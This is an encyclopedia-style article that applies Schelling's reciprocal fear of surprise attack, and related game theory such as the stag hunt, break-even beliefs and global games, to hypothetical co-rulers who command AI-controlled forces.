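# Reciprocal fear of surprise attack among rulers who share power and command AI-controlled force

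## Rulers who share power and fear one another

Reciprocal fear of surprise attack is a situation in which armed parties who would all prefer peace may attack anyway, because each fears that another is about to strike first. The name comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's 1958 paper *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*. Schelling had the United States and the Soviet Union in mind, but the same situation can arise within one government among co-rulers, a handful of people who govern together and none of whom can simply dismiss the others.

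Suppose that three co-rulers each command an AI-controlled force. Ada has the country's armed drones, Bruno its police robots, and Carla the cyber systems that can cut off power and communications. They divide revenue and offices by agreement, but no court can try them and no army outside their control can enforce the agreement. All three prefer this arrangement to a fight, which would ruin much of what they share and might kill whoever lost.

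One evening Ada learns that Bruno has moved two hundred robots to a depot near her house. He may be guarding against looters, or he may be planning to arrest her before morning. If she waits and he is planning an arrest, she loses everything. If she sends the drones now, she destroys his robots in the depot but starts the fight she wanted to avoid. Bruno can work this out too. He knows that the move looks bad, and the more he thinks about how Ada will interpret it, the more reason he has to attack first. Carla has to guess what both of them will do.

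AI-controlled force here means weapons, robots, police or cyber systems that carry out a ruler's orders through AI instead of soldiers and officials. The case is hypothetical, since no group of rulers has yet held such force.

### Hobbes on attacking for safety

Hobbes described this predicament in *Leviathan* (1651), where he asked how people would treat one another without a common power strong enough to keep them all in awe. He started from the premise that people are roughly equal, since even the weakest man can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others who face the same danger. Strength alone therefore makes nobody safe. He then named three causes of quarrel. Competition makes men attack for gain, diffidence (distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation, often over trifles such as a word or a smile.

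Hobbes used "diffidence" to mean distrust. A diffident man may want nothing that his neighbour owns, but he cannot be sure that the neighbour will leave him alone, and if he waits, the neighbour can choose when to attack. Hobbes concluded that the most reasonable way for such a man to secure himself is "anticipation", which means mastering other people by force or trickery until no remaining power could endanger him. Hobbes did not consider this wicked, and thought it was no more than self-preservation required.

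Bruno might send his robots to attack Ada because he wants her share of the revenue, because he is angry that she mocked him in council, or because he believes her drones are about to attack him. The raid would look the same in each case, but the remedies differ. Convincing proof that Ada will stay peaceful removes his reason to attack if he is afraid, but not if he is greedy, and in that case it may even encourage him.

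Hobbes also saw that these motives reinforce one another. Some men enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their security requires. Others "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds", but they cannot survive for long by only defending themselves, so they must expand too. The economists Baliga and Sjöström (2011), in *The Hobbesian Trap*, read this as Hobbes's argument that war is likely because a few people who want conflict can make everyone aggressive in self-defence.

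War in Hobbes's sense also does not require fighting. He compared it to foul weather, which is an inclination to rain over many days rather than a shower or two. War is likewise a period when everyone knows that the others are willing to fight, so Ada, Bruno and Carla could be at war for twenty years without firing a shot. Hobbes found the same condition among kings, whom he pictured in the "posture of gladiators", with guns and garrisons on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. He thought their subjects could bear this, since they could carry on their trades behind the forts.

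Co-rulers are less protected from one another than kings of separate countries are, because no frontier runs between them. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) gave the fact that states are harder to destroy than people as one of the main reasons why life among states is less brutal than Hobbes's state of nature. A co-ruler has the weapons of a state but is about as easy to kill as anyone else. Hobbes's solution, a common power, is not available to co-rulers, because they are that power for the rest of the country and have none above them.

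### The householder and the burglar

Schelling told the modern version of the story in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder wants to shoot, and so shoot first. He may also think that the householder suspects him of wanting to shoot, and so on. Schelling observed that self-defence becomes ambiguous when each man is only trying to avoid being shot in self-defence.

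This is a purer case than Hobbes's because it doesn't require anyone who enjoys conquest. Each man need only prefer shooting first to being shot first, and prefer most of all that nobody shoots. Schelling worried that a temptation to strike first, too small to move either side by itself, might grow as each side allowed for the other's fear. He wrote that this intuition might be wrong as logic and still be dangerous in practice, because people who sense that a situation is explosive may "respond by exploding". His paper set out to test whether two fully rational players could reason their way into an attack like this, and the first model he tried did not behave as the story suggests.

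*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of ignorance that the burglar story combines. Mistrust is uncertainty about what the other side wants or can do. Misperception is a faulty view of what the other side has done. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the other side believes. The householder does not know whether the burglar is a killer, may mistake a twitch of the hand for an aimed gun, and does not know what the burglar thinks of him. Ada is in the same position at the depot. Bruno could reassure her about one of these without settling the others. Even if she were certain that he was peaceable, she might still fear that he had misread her.

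Schelling thought the standoff between an armed householder and an armed burglar was logically equivalent to the problem of business partners who distrust each other. Each partner feels some temptation to run off with the joint assets, suspects the other of the same, and realises that the other may suspect him. Schelling also gave the example of a gang under police pressure, which may want to kill the members most likely to talk, while those members may talk to save themselves. Co-rulers are more like the business partners than like the householder and burglar. The householder loses nothing if the burglar vanishes for good, whereas the partners share a business that both want to keep. That business also tempts each partner to betray the other, because it has assets to steal.

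### From bombers to factions in one government

Schelling came to the subject from economics. According to *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), a history based partly on interviews and letters, he was trained to build models of national income and spent the summer of 1957 visiting the RAND Corporation, a think tank that the US Air Force funded. He wrote his paper on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack in London between February and April 1958.

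Schelling's paper drew on the nuclear forces of the time. To keep a Soviet surprise attack from catching its bombers on the ground, the US Strategic Air Command had begun to hold up to a third of them ready to take off within fifteen minutes. Because the bombers would sometimes take off on false alarms, planners had them fly to a set point and go on to their targets only if they received a further order. In April 1958 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles recognized that the Soviets might not know whether the approaching planes meant a real attack, and might launch their own. That same month the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, described a scenario in which two bomber fleets met over the Arctic after a false alarm and each took the sight of the other as proof that war had begun. According to Wilson, Schelling thought that neither superpower was likely to choose a nuclear war but that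 both might stumble into one. RAND printed the paper that spring, and it became chapter 9 of *The Strategy of Conflict*.

Over the following decades, political scientists extended the idea from superpowers to smaller and smaller groups. Jervis worked with the broader security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Posen (1993), in *The Security Dilemma and Ethnic Conflict*, applied that dilemma to ethnic and religious groups that suddenly had to protect themselves when an empire fell apart, as in Yugoslavia. Such groups, he argued, often cannot tell a neighbour's defensive forces from offensive ones, and often find that attack works better than defence. When both are true, any crisis gives everyone a reason to act early.

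In *The Enemy Within*, Roessler (2011) examined this problem within functioning governments in sub-Saharan Africa, where rulers shared control of the state's armed force with the allies who had helped them to power. No faction could be sure that the others would not use their soldiers to take full control, so each guarded against a first strike. In his data, rulers were significantly more likely to exclude these allies from government than to exclude other groups in it, even though doing so raised the risk of a later civil war with them. This pattern is consistent with fear, but a ruler who only wanted a larger share of power might also exclude these allies first.

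Precautions against a coup can add to the danger. Cullen Hendrix, reviewing Roessler's later book on the subject, explains that members of a ruling coalition place trusted people in the security services because nobody can credibly promise not to stage a coup. Those appointments alarm the rest of the coalition and give them a motive to strike first. Bruno's robots in the depot could be this kind of precaution.

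### Three games that look alike

Game theorists study such situations as games. A game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff for each player from every combination of choices. A payoff is a number showing how much a player values an outcome, all things considered, and higher is better. A set of choices is an equilibrium if no player would gain by changing only their own choice, even if nobody likes the outcome.

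With only Ada and Bruno, each ruler can either attack or show restraint. Each ruler's payoff is R if both show restraint, F if they strike an unsuspecting rival, W if both strike at once, and S if they hold back while the rival strikes. In the tables below, Ada's payoff comes first and Bruno's second.

The **stag hunt** takes its name from a story of Rousseau's. As Jervis retells it, hunters who keep to their posts will catch a stag and all eat well. If one of them runs after a rabbit, he gets the rabbit, which he likes less than stag, and the others get nothing. Schelling's own example of a surprise attack has this form, with R = 1, F = 0.5, W = 0 and S = −0.5:

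| | Bruno shows restraint | Bruno attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada shows restraint** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| **Ada attacks** | 0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If Ada expects restraint from Bruno, she does best by holding back too (1 against 0.5). If she expects an attack, she does best by attacking (0 against −0.5). Mutual restraint and mutual attack are therefore both equilibria. Both rulers prefer mutual restraint, but neither can bring it about alone, and a ruler who holds back while the other attacks gets the worst payoff in the table. In *The Stag Hunt*, Brian Skyrms calls this a tension between risk and mutual benefit. In his simplest version of the game, a rabbit is worth the same whatever the other hunters do. Surprise attack fits a variation, which he also counts as a stag hunt, where attacking is worth more if the other side holds back, because it is better to catch a rival off guard than to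 meet him in an open fight.

Baliga and Sjöström also find this game in Hobbes, who told men to seek peace as far as they had hope of obtaining it, and otherwise to use all the advantages of war. Jervis writes that a hunter might leave his post because he doesn't understand the situation, can't resist chasing a rabbit, or fears that another hunter is unreliable. Voicing this fear makes things worse, because the others then begin to doubt him.

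Raise F from 0.5 to 1.5, so that a successful surprise is worth more than the arrangement, and the stag hunt becomes a **prisoner's dilemma**:

| | Bruno shows restraint | Bruno attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada shows restraint** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Ada attacks** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

Now Ada and Bruno each do better by attacking, whatever the other does, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium, though both would be better off if neither attacked. The mathematician Albert Tucker illustrated this kind of game with the familiar story of two prisoners tempted to betray each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, he wanted to explain to psychologists a game that Flood and Dresher had devised and that two of their colleagues had played a hundred times in 1950.

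The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are easy to confuse because in both games everyone prefers peace to open war. They differ in whether a ruler also prefers peace to a successful surprise attack. In the stag hunt rulers do, so Ada will hold back if she is certain that Bruno will, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma that certainty would give her a reason to attack. Many Cold War strategists saw the nuclear standoff as a prisoner's dilemma. Wilson points out that war would have been almost inevitable if they were right, and Schelling did not believe that it was.

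Jervis notes that if the players expect to meet again indefinitely, the prisoner's dilemma becomes much more like a stag hunt, since neither wants to lose the other's cooperation. This helps co-rulers less, because a first strike that kills or disarms the rival also ends the repeated game and removes the rival's chance to punish. Jervis also warns that leaders cannot bind their future selves or their successors, which applies fully to co-rulers. Even if Bruno would never betray Ada today, he may think differently in five years or have an ambitious heir.

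**Chicken** is the game of two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Keep F at 1.5 and lower W from 0 to −1, so that an open fight becomes the worst outcome of all:

| | Bruno shows restraint | Bruno attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada shows restraint** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **Ada attacks** | 1.5, −0.5 | −1, −1 |

Each ruler would still like to take the other by surprise, but a ruler who expects an attack does better to yield (−0.5) than to fight (−1). If neither ruler chooses at random, the equilibria are the two outcomes in which one attacks and the other yields. Doubt about Bruno therefore makes Ada less inclined to attack in chicken, whereas it makes her more inclined to attack in a stag hunt. Baliga and Sjöström observe that uncertainty can promote peace in chicken by restraining greed. A ruling group would be playing chicken if its weapons were so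 destructive that exile or submission was better than any open fight.

R and S are the same in all three tables. Only the payoffs for a successful surprise and for an open fight change. Ada would have to estimate both, for Bruno as well as for herself, before deciding about the depot.

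## The payoffs that make striking first rational

Ada's decision about the depot turns on her four payoffs: R for mutual restraint, F for a successful surprise, W for an open fight and S for being caught off guard. Suppose that R = 100, F = 80, W = 30 and S = 0, and that Bruno's numbers are the same:

| | Bruno shows restraint | Bruno attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada shows restraint** | 100, 100 | 0, 80 |
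| **Ada attacks** | 80, 0 | 30, 30 |

The two ends of the payoff scale are arbitrary. S = 0 means only that Ada likes this outcome least, not that she is indifferent to her own death. The numbers in between have an exact meaning. F = 80 means that Ada would be as content with a surprise attack that was sure to succeed as with an 80 per cent chance of keeping the arrangement and a 20 per cent chance of Bruno catching her off guard.

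*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) distinguishes two motives for attack. The predatory motive is F − R, the gain from attacking a rival who would have stayed peaceful. For Ada it is −20, so she would not attack if she were sure Bruno would stay peaceful. The preemptive motive is W − S, the gain from attacking a rival who is about to attack. For Ada it is 30, because an open fight is bad but much better than being taken by surprise.

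### When the rulers know everything about each other

Suppose first that all of these payoffs are common knowledge, meaning that Ada and Bruno both know them, each knows the other knows them, and so on without end. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, because a ruler who broke it would get 80 instead of 100. In general, mutual restraint is an equilibrium if and only if R is at least as large as F for each ruler.

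W and S do not appear in this condition. Mutual restraint is still an equilibrium if S falls from 0 to minus a million. In that equilibrium each ruler is certain that the other will hold back, so the chance of ending up with S is zero.

Mutual attack is also an equilibrium if W is greater than S. Common knowledge of the payoffs therefore makes restraint possible but not certain, because Ada can know Bruno's payoffs and still not know whether he will attack.

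### The break-even belief

Let p be Ada's estimate of the probability that Bruno is about to attack. Her expected payoff is 100 × (1 − p) + 0 × p if she holds back and 80 × (1 − p) + 30 × p if she attacks. Holding back is better at p = 0.1, by 90 to 75, and attacking is better at p = 0.6, by 50 to 40. Both are worth 60 at p = 0.4, which is her break-even belief. Above it, she does better to strike first.

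To find it in general, compare the two mistakes that Ada might make. If she attacks a peaceful Bruno, she loses R − F. If she waits for a Bruno who is about to attack, she loses W − S. Attacking is better when p × (W − S) is greater than (1 − p) × (R − F), which happens when p is above

p* = (R − F) / ((R − F) + (W − S)).

With Ada's numbers, this threshold is 20 / (20 + 30) = 0.4. She can therefore be right to send the drones even if she thinks Bruno is probably only guarding against looters and she prefers the arrangement to anything she could win by force. At p = 0.45, she expects 55 from waiting and 57.5 from attacking, even though she thinks an attack would probably turn out to have been a mistake.

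The formula applies when R is greater than F and W is greater than S, as in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, Ada does better to attack whatever she expects the other ruler to do. If R is greater than F but S is greater than W, she does better to hold back whatever she expects, because she would rather absorb an attack than attack too.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, worked out an early version of this threshold for nuclear war in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg 1960). Each superpower chooses between Strike and Wait, and the Soviet Union's "critical risk" is the probability of an American strike at which it would be indifferent between the two. His formula is a special case of the one above, because he gave a striker the same payoff whether or not the other side was also about to strike. If Ada made that assumption, W would equal F and her threshold would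 fall to 20 / 100, or 0.2. The assumption suits a missile force that can destroy its target whatever the target was planning, but it suits co-rulers badly if a raid on an alert rival usually ends in a street battle.

People usually discussed deterrence as making a Soviet first strike look worse than peace, which here means keeping F below R. Ellsberg used the formula to point out that deterrence can fail even when F is far below R, if the Soviet Union thinks an American strike is likely enough and expects to do much worse by waiting for it.

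### Changing one payoff at a time

The table below starts from the running example and changes a single payoff in each row.

| | R | F | W | S | Break-even belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 100 | 80 | 30 | 0 | 0.40 |
| A successful surprise gains less | 100 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0.57 |
| The victim of a surprise loses less | 100 | 80 | 30 | 25 | 0.80 |
| An open fight costs more | 100 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 0.67 |
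| The arrangement is worth less | 90 | 80 | 30 | 0 | 0.25 |

F falls when Ada can win the fight but cannot use what she wins. She might capture Bruno's police robots and find that they obey only him, or that the towns he governed stop paying taxes. Jervis makes a similar point about states, which may leave a neighbour's territory alone because it lacks raw materials or would be costly to garrison. With F at 60, Ada strikes only if she thinks Bruno is more likely than not to attack.

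S rises when a ruler can survive a surprise attack with something left. Ada might keep some of her drones where Bruno cannot reach them, or trust that a defeated ruler will be allowed a comfortable exile instead of being executed. Raising S by 25 doubles her break-even belief to 0.8, while lowering F by 25 raises it only to 0.6. This fits Jervis's view that the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. His example is a proposal in the 1970s to guarantee white Rhodesians fair payment for their property if they left the country. Many were willing to stay if most others stayed, but nobody wanted to be among the last to leave, when property would fetch little. Guaranteeing payment even to those who left late would remove the reason to leave early, and so could persuade people to stay.

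In models at the other extreme, the loser gets almost nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of a race to build artificial general intelligence, gives the second-placed competitor a payoff of about zero and no means of retaliating.

W falls when an open fight would do more damage. With W at 10 Ada waits longer, and if W fell to 0 she would never gain by striking first, since fighting would be no better than being caught off guard. Yet making war more destructive would not necessarily make co-rulers safer, because each can exploit the other's fear of it. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström 2019) presents a bargaining model in which each side can seize part of a disputed territory and leave the other to choose between conceding and fighting. In that model, a higher cost of conflict can make fighting more likely, because each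 side expects the other to concede more and so seizes more, and sometimes both seize territory at once. In the terms used here, greater damage from war lowers W but can also raise F.

R, the value of the arrangement itself, can fall without anyone becoming more hostile. If a bad harvest cuts the revenue that the rulers share and R drops to 90, Ada's break-even belief falls to 0.25, and a troop movement she would have ignored last year becomes a reason to attack. Rulers can also raise R by making themselves useful to one another. Jervis recalls that when Ethiopia asked for guarantees that a neighbouring territory would not join a hostile alliance, a spokesman for the territory replied that the railway linking them was guarantee enough, because the territory could not do without the revenue it brought. Jervis also warns that others can demand more from a partner who clearly needs the arrangement.

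In practice, several payoffs usually change at once. Ellsberg's example was a plan to station American missiles in Europe at fixed, unprotected sites. The missiles would slightly lower the Soviet payoff from striking first, which by itself would improve deterrence. But they would be easy to destroy in a surprise attack and dangerous if fired first, so they would sharply lower the Soviet payoff from waiting for an American strike. The Soviet critical risk would fall. The American payoff from striking first would also rise, so the Soviet Union would have more reason to expect a strike. Ellsberg preferred missiles on submarines, which are hard to destroy and need not make a first strike by their owner much more effective. Ada would create the same problem as the European bases if she parked her drones in the open, ten minutes' flight from Bruno's barracks.

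### Restraint repeated year after year

The break-even belief shows what Ada should do given her estimate of p, but not how she arrives at that estimate. Common knowledge of the payoffs doesn't determine it either, since both equilibria are consistent with that knowledge. Chassang and Padró i Miquel relax the common knowledge slightly and find that W and S then matter a great deal. They published the final version of their paper under the same title in *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* (2010).

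In the model, two armed groups choose between peace and attack in every period, without seeing each other's choice. If both choose peace, each receives a payoff π for that period and they choose again in the next. If either attacks, the choosing ends, and each group receives a one-time payoff of F if it alone attacked, W if both attacked, or S if only the other attacked. These payoffs cover the whole war that follows, including any retaliation. The model assumes that F is greater than W and W is greater than S, so striking first is always better than striking second.

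One unit received next period is worth δ today, where δ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Permanent peace that gives a ruler π each period is therefore worth π + δπ + δ²π + … = π/(1 − δ), which is R in the running example. If the arrangement gives Ada 10 a year and δ is 0.9, R is 10/0.1 = 100.

This makes R depend on patience as well as on revenue. If Ada is old, or expects a rival to replace her soon, her δ may be 0.85, and the same 10 a year is worth only about 67 to her. A surprise attack that yields 80 is then worth more than peace, so the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

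If the payoffs are common knowledge, peace can last in the repeated game when π/(1 − δ) is at least F. The model then lets the payoff from peace vary at random from one period to the next. Before choosing, each group sees only a private estimate of the current value, with a small error that is independent of the other group's. Ada might put this year's value at 10.1 while Bruno puts it at 9.9, and neither knows the other's figure.

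They then let the errors shrink towards zero, and after that they let the random variation shrink too, until the game is almost the same as the one with common knowledge. The result is not almost the same. When the two sides have equal payoffs, peace survives only if

R − F is greater than W − S.

Restraint survives only if a ruler loses more by attacking a peaceful rival (R − F) than by waiting when the rival is hostile (W − S). In the running example these losses are 20 and 30, so the arrangement fails. R would have to be above F + W − S, which is 110. At δ = 0.9, each ruler would need more than 11 a year from the arrangement, but receives 10. Under common knowledge, the requirement was only 8.

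Game theorists call a choice in a symmetric two-player game **risk-dominant** if it is better when the other player is equally likely to do either thing. If Ada gives Bruno a one-half chance of attacking, she can expect 50 from restraint and 55 from attack, so attack is risk-dominant. Attack is risk-dominant whenever the break-even belief is below one half. In Schelling's own example, with payoffs of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5, the break-even belief is exactly one half, so neither choice is risk-dominant.

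If the rulers' payoffs differ, restraint passes when the product of their two values of R − F exceeds the product of their two values of W − S. A lecture on these games from MIT OpenCourseWare defines risk dominance in a way that simplifies this condition. Restraint passes if the two rulers' break-even beliefs add up to more than 1, so a calm ruler can make up for a nervous one. Suppose only Bruno gains the protection that raises S to 25. His break-even belief is then 0.8 and Ada's is still 0.4. These add up to 1.2, so the arrangement passes, though Ada's payoffs have not changed.

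Passing the test does not guarantee peace, because mutual attack remains an equilibrium in this model under any arrangement. A ruler who is sure that the other will attack always does better by attacking too. The test identifies arrangements in which restraint can survive a little doubt about whether the other will attack.

### Why a tiny error has such a large effect

Errors too small to matter on their own bring down an arrangement worth 100 to everyone because Ada must think about Bruno's estimate.

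Suppose the arrangement's value varies with tax receipts and could in principle drop below 80. This year it is 100, and each ruler's estimate is within 1 point of the true value. A ruler who estimates it below 80 attacks whatever the other does, because a surprise attack would then be worth more than peace. Now suppose Ada's estimate is just above 80. If Bruno held back, she would prefer to hold back too, but only by a fraction of a point. Bruno's estimate is as likely to be lower than hers as higher, so there is almost an even chance that it is below 80 and he will attack. She would lose 30 if he did, so she attacks too.

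Bruno can follow this reasoning, so he knows that Ada attacks at estimates a little above 80. That makes a slightly higher estimate unsafe too, and the argument repeats. At every step, a ruler whose estimate is at the edge of the dangerous range thinks there is an even chance that the other's estimate is inside it. She loses 30 if it is and she doesn't attack, and her estimate minus 80 if it isn't and she does. The range stops growing only when these two losses are equal, at an estimate of 110. The true worth of 100 is inside the range, so both rulers attack, though each is certain that the arrangement is worth at least 98 to both of them.

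Smaller errors would not help. If the estimates were accurate to a hundredth of a point, the steps would be shorter and more numerous, but Ada would still have no idea whether her estimate was the higher or the lower of the two. The even chance comes from this ignorance, so it doesn't depend on how far apart the estimates are. Morris and Shin (2000), in *Global Games*, a survey of such models, credit the argument to the game theorists Carlsson and van Damme. They also show that a player need not work through every step. A ruler who estimates the worth of the arrangement, assumes that the other is equally likely to make either choice, and picks the better option will act the same way as one who reasons perfectly.

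The argument must start from some possibility, however remote, that the arrangement could become so poor that a ruler would attack regardless. Morris and Shin note that this "grain of doubt" has been linked to Schelling's work on surprise attack. The argument can also start from doubt about a rival's character rather than about the arrangement's worth.

Ada and Bruno could telephone each other to compare estimates, but neither could fully trust what the other said. Morris and Shin describe when such talk works, using two investors whose project pays only if both join. If an investor who stays out gains nothing from the other's joining, both can honestly report what they know and reach the best outcome. If he does gain, he has a reason to talk the other into joining whatever his own plans are. Fully honest reports are then no longer an equilibrium, though partly informative talk may still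 improve matters. Co-rulers are in this second position, because a ruler who means to attack gets 80 if the rival is relaxed and only 30 if the rival is ready, and so has a reason to make a reassuring call.

There are two serious objections to relying on the test. Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, accept the mathematics but doubt that its setting is realistic. As the errors vanish, each side becomes almost certain of what the other wants, while they think real opponents are often very unsure. They therefore study large uncertainty and find that it too can determine which outcome occurs, through a somewhat different mechanism.

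The other objection comes from Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*. An action is rationalizable if some consistent set of beliefs about what the others will do and why would justify it. In a stag hunt, both restraint and attack are rationalizable. Weinstein and Yildiz prove that, if the possible payoffs and beliefs are varied enough, then for any rationalizable action, a very slight change in a player's beliefs can make it the only rationalizable one. The private errors described above lead Ada to attack, but some other equally small change in her beliefs would lead her to hold back.

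The comparison of R − F with W − S has been proved for one kind of small doubt, and a different kind could favour restraint in the same arrangement. But the kind in the model is natural, since people who run a country together look at the same facts and judge them a little differently. An arrangement that fails the test is in trouble under quite ordinary conditions, so the comparison is still useful to co-rulers, who should want to pass it by a wide margin.

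### More weapons

In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, more weapons on both sides always make peace easier to keep under common knowledge. They assume that more weapons make war more painful for everyone, which lowers F, the only war payoff that matters in this case. With private estimates, the preemptive motive matters too, and more weapons can strengthen it. Weapons are destabilising when adding more lowers S, the victim's payoff, by more than it lowers F and W combined.

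The economists explain how this can happen with a simple model of war. Two sides fight over a prize, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total weapons. A side's weapons count for more if it strikes first and for less if it is caught off guard. Each side also suffers damage that depends on how many effective weapons the other has left.

Suppose that the prize is worth 80, that a first strike makes Ada's drones count for half as many again, and that a surprise halves the effective number of Bruno's. Whoever strikes first then wins three times in four. Suppose also that fewer than ten effective drones do no damage worth counting, while ten or more wreck the other side's half of the capital, at a cost of 60. If R is 100, the payoffs depend on the number of drones as follows:

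| Drones on each side | F | W | S | R − F | W − S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 40 | 20 | restraint can survive |
| 8 | 60 | 40 | −40 | 40 | 80 | restraint fails |
| 24 | 0 | −20 | −40 | 100 | 20 | restraint can survive |

Going from six drones to eight changes nothing for an attacker, but the victim now faces the equivalent of twelve drones instead of nine. That is enough to wreck a district, so each ruler has much more to fear from waiting. With 24 on each side, the victim can retaliate with just the drones that survive a surprise attack. An attack then ruins everyone, whoever starts it, and the motive to preempt shrinks again.

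These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that the economists prove for damage that rises steeply over some range and then levels off. The economists suggest that this pattern may explain why nuclear weapons seem to have kept the superpowers from fighting each other directly, while semi-automatic rifles have fuelled civil wars in Africa, but they do not test this interpretation on data. The calming effect of very large arsenals also depends on the assumption that, with enough weapons, it hardly matters who strikes first. That assumption may not hold if one side can disable the other's weapons before they are used. If a rival could switch off a huge arsenal in a minute, W − S would be as large as ever.

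### Unequal weapons

Inequality between the sides also has different effects under common knowledge and private estimates. Under common knowledge it only makes peace harder to keep, because the stronger side has more to gain from attacking. Under private estimates it can preserve a peace that equals would lose. When one side is much stronger, neither gains much by striking first, since the stronger side will win either way.

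Restraint fails when Ada and Bruno have eight drones each, but it can survive if Ada has 8,000 and Bruno still has eight. Bruno then loses nearly everything whether he strikes first or waits, so his break-even belief is close to 1. Ada can see this and has little reason to expect a desperate attack from him. Her own predatory motive is still negative, because the prize of 80 is worth less to her than the arrangement.

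Peace survives here only because the prize is so small. If taking over Bruno's share were worth 130, Ada would gain by attacking, because he could not hurt her. To deter her, he would need at least twenty drones. Ten would be left after a surprise attack, and they could do 60 in damage, reducing her gain to 70. The economists therefore warn against reading their result as a case for a monopoly of force. They favour "restrained superiority", in which the weaker side can still make an attack unprofitable. They also suggest that outsiders may make war more likely if they arm the weaker side until it equals the stronger.

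### Shields and outside help

Defences can reduce the fear of attack by reducing the victim's losses. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2008), in *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances*, studied this with American missile defence in mind. A shield that only Ada has makes her less afraid of waiting and lowers Bruno's payoff from attacking her. But it also protects her from his retaliation if she attacks, so her own F rises. Which effect is larger depends partly on patience. The shield reduces Ada's fear only by what it saves her in the first round of fighting, but if she attacks, it protects her in every later round. For patient rulers the second effect is larger, and the shield endangers the peace unless it is far more useful against a surprise attack than in an open fight.

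Outside powers can also change the payoffs by promising to stop a war. If the payoffs are common knowledge, a promise to intervene late does harm, because an attacker keeps the gains of surprise and escapes the long war that would have followed. The promise can help when each ruler has only a private estimate of the payoffs, because it also rescues the victim.

Suppose that a successful surprise gives Ada 26 in the first year and 6 in every later year, that an open fight gives each side 3 a year, and that the victim of a surprise gets nothing. With δ = 0.9, these payoffs add up to the F, W and S of the running example. Now suppose that a neighbouring state will end any war after one year and impose a settlement worth 7 a year to each ruler. F rises from 80 to 89, so attacking becomes more tempting. But W is now 66 and S is 63, so the preemptive motive, W − S, falls from 30 to 3. R − F is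 11, which is larger, so the arrangement that failed before now passes. If the neighbour took ten years to arrive, R − F would be about 16.5 and W − S about 19.5, and restraint would fail again.

Whether late help is better than none depends on how the war develops. If the victim of a surprise attack keeps falling further behind, any promise of intervention helps, and a promise of earlier intervention helps more. If the victim can recover and strike back, very late help only spares the attacker from retaliation, and the economists conclude that staying out would be better.

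A promise to help only the victim avoids this trade-off because it raises S without raising F. The economists prove that in their model such a promise always makes peace easier to keep under strategic risk, even if only one side has such an ally. But the ally must be able to tell who attacked first. If Ada and Bruno could each blame the other for the first shot, the promise would cover the aggressor as well as the victim, and would be no better than a shield.

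## How a small doubt can grow into an attack

So far Ada and Bruno have differed only over how much their arrangement is worth. But Ada may also have doubts about Bruno himself. He may want her drones, lose his temper, or have a deputy who sends the robots out by mistake. Schelling started from doubts like these when he tested whether mutual fear could lead two rational players to attack.

### When everyone knows the odds

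Schelling first described the fear as an endless series of probabilities: the chance that Bruno wants to attack, the chance that he thinks Ada wants to, the chance that he thinks she suspects him, and so on. He gave this up because nothing connects one probability to the next. A ruler has to guess each one separately, and can make only as many guesses as time and stamina allow.

Schelling then reduced the problem to two numbers, each player's chance of attacking when he should not. A player might do so because he is irrational, because others have misjudged what he wants, or because someone launches his force by accident. Both players know both numbers. Schelling also assumed that two players who can both see that mutual restraint is best for them will choose it, unless these chances make attacking the better choice.

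In his own example, the payoffs are 1 for mutual restraint, 0.5 for a lone attacker, −0.5 for the victim and 0 for an open fight. Suppose that Ada and Bruno each have a 0.2 chance of attacking by mistake. If both intend restraint, the probability of no attack is 0.64, and the payoffs from the two possible lone attacks cancel out, so Ada's expected payoff is 0.64. If she attacks deliberately, she has a 0.8 chance of catching Bruno unprepared, so her expected payoff is only 0.4. She therefore holds back, and so does Bruno. The doubt lowers each ruler's expected payoff from 1 to 0.64, but it does not change what either chooses, so the chance that Bruno attacks is still 0.2.

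If Bruno's chance rises to 0.8 while Ada's stays at 0.2, Ada can expect −0.14 from restraint and 0.1 from attack, so she attacks. Bruno has little to fear from Ada's mistakes and would hold back if she held back. But he can do her calculation too, so he sees that she will attack and attacks as well, which makes a fight certain.

The dividing line in Schelling's model is 1 − h, where h is the payoff from a lone attack. Here it is 0.5, which is also each ruler's break-even belief. If both rulers' initial chances of attacking are below the line, fear does not raise them. If either is even slightly above it, both rulers attack, whatever the other chance is.

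Fear does not multiply as expected because both rulers know the chances it would start from. If each ruler puts the chance of the other attacking at 0.2, Ada knows that Bruno is not frightened enough to strike, because he would have to put the chance of her attacking above 0.5. She therefore has no reason to fear a strike driven by his fear, and he has no reason to worry that she fears one. If either chance is above 0.5, ordinary fear of that ruler is already enough to start the fight.

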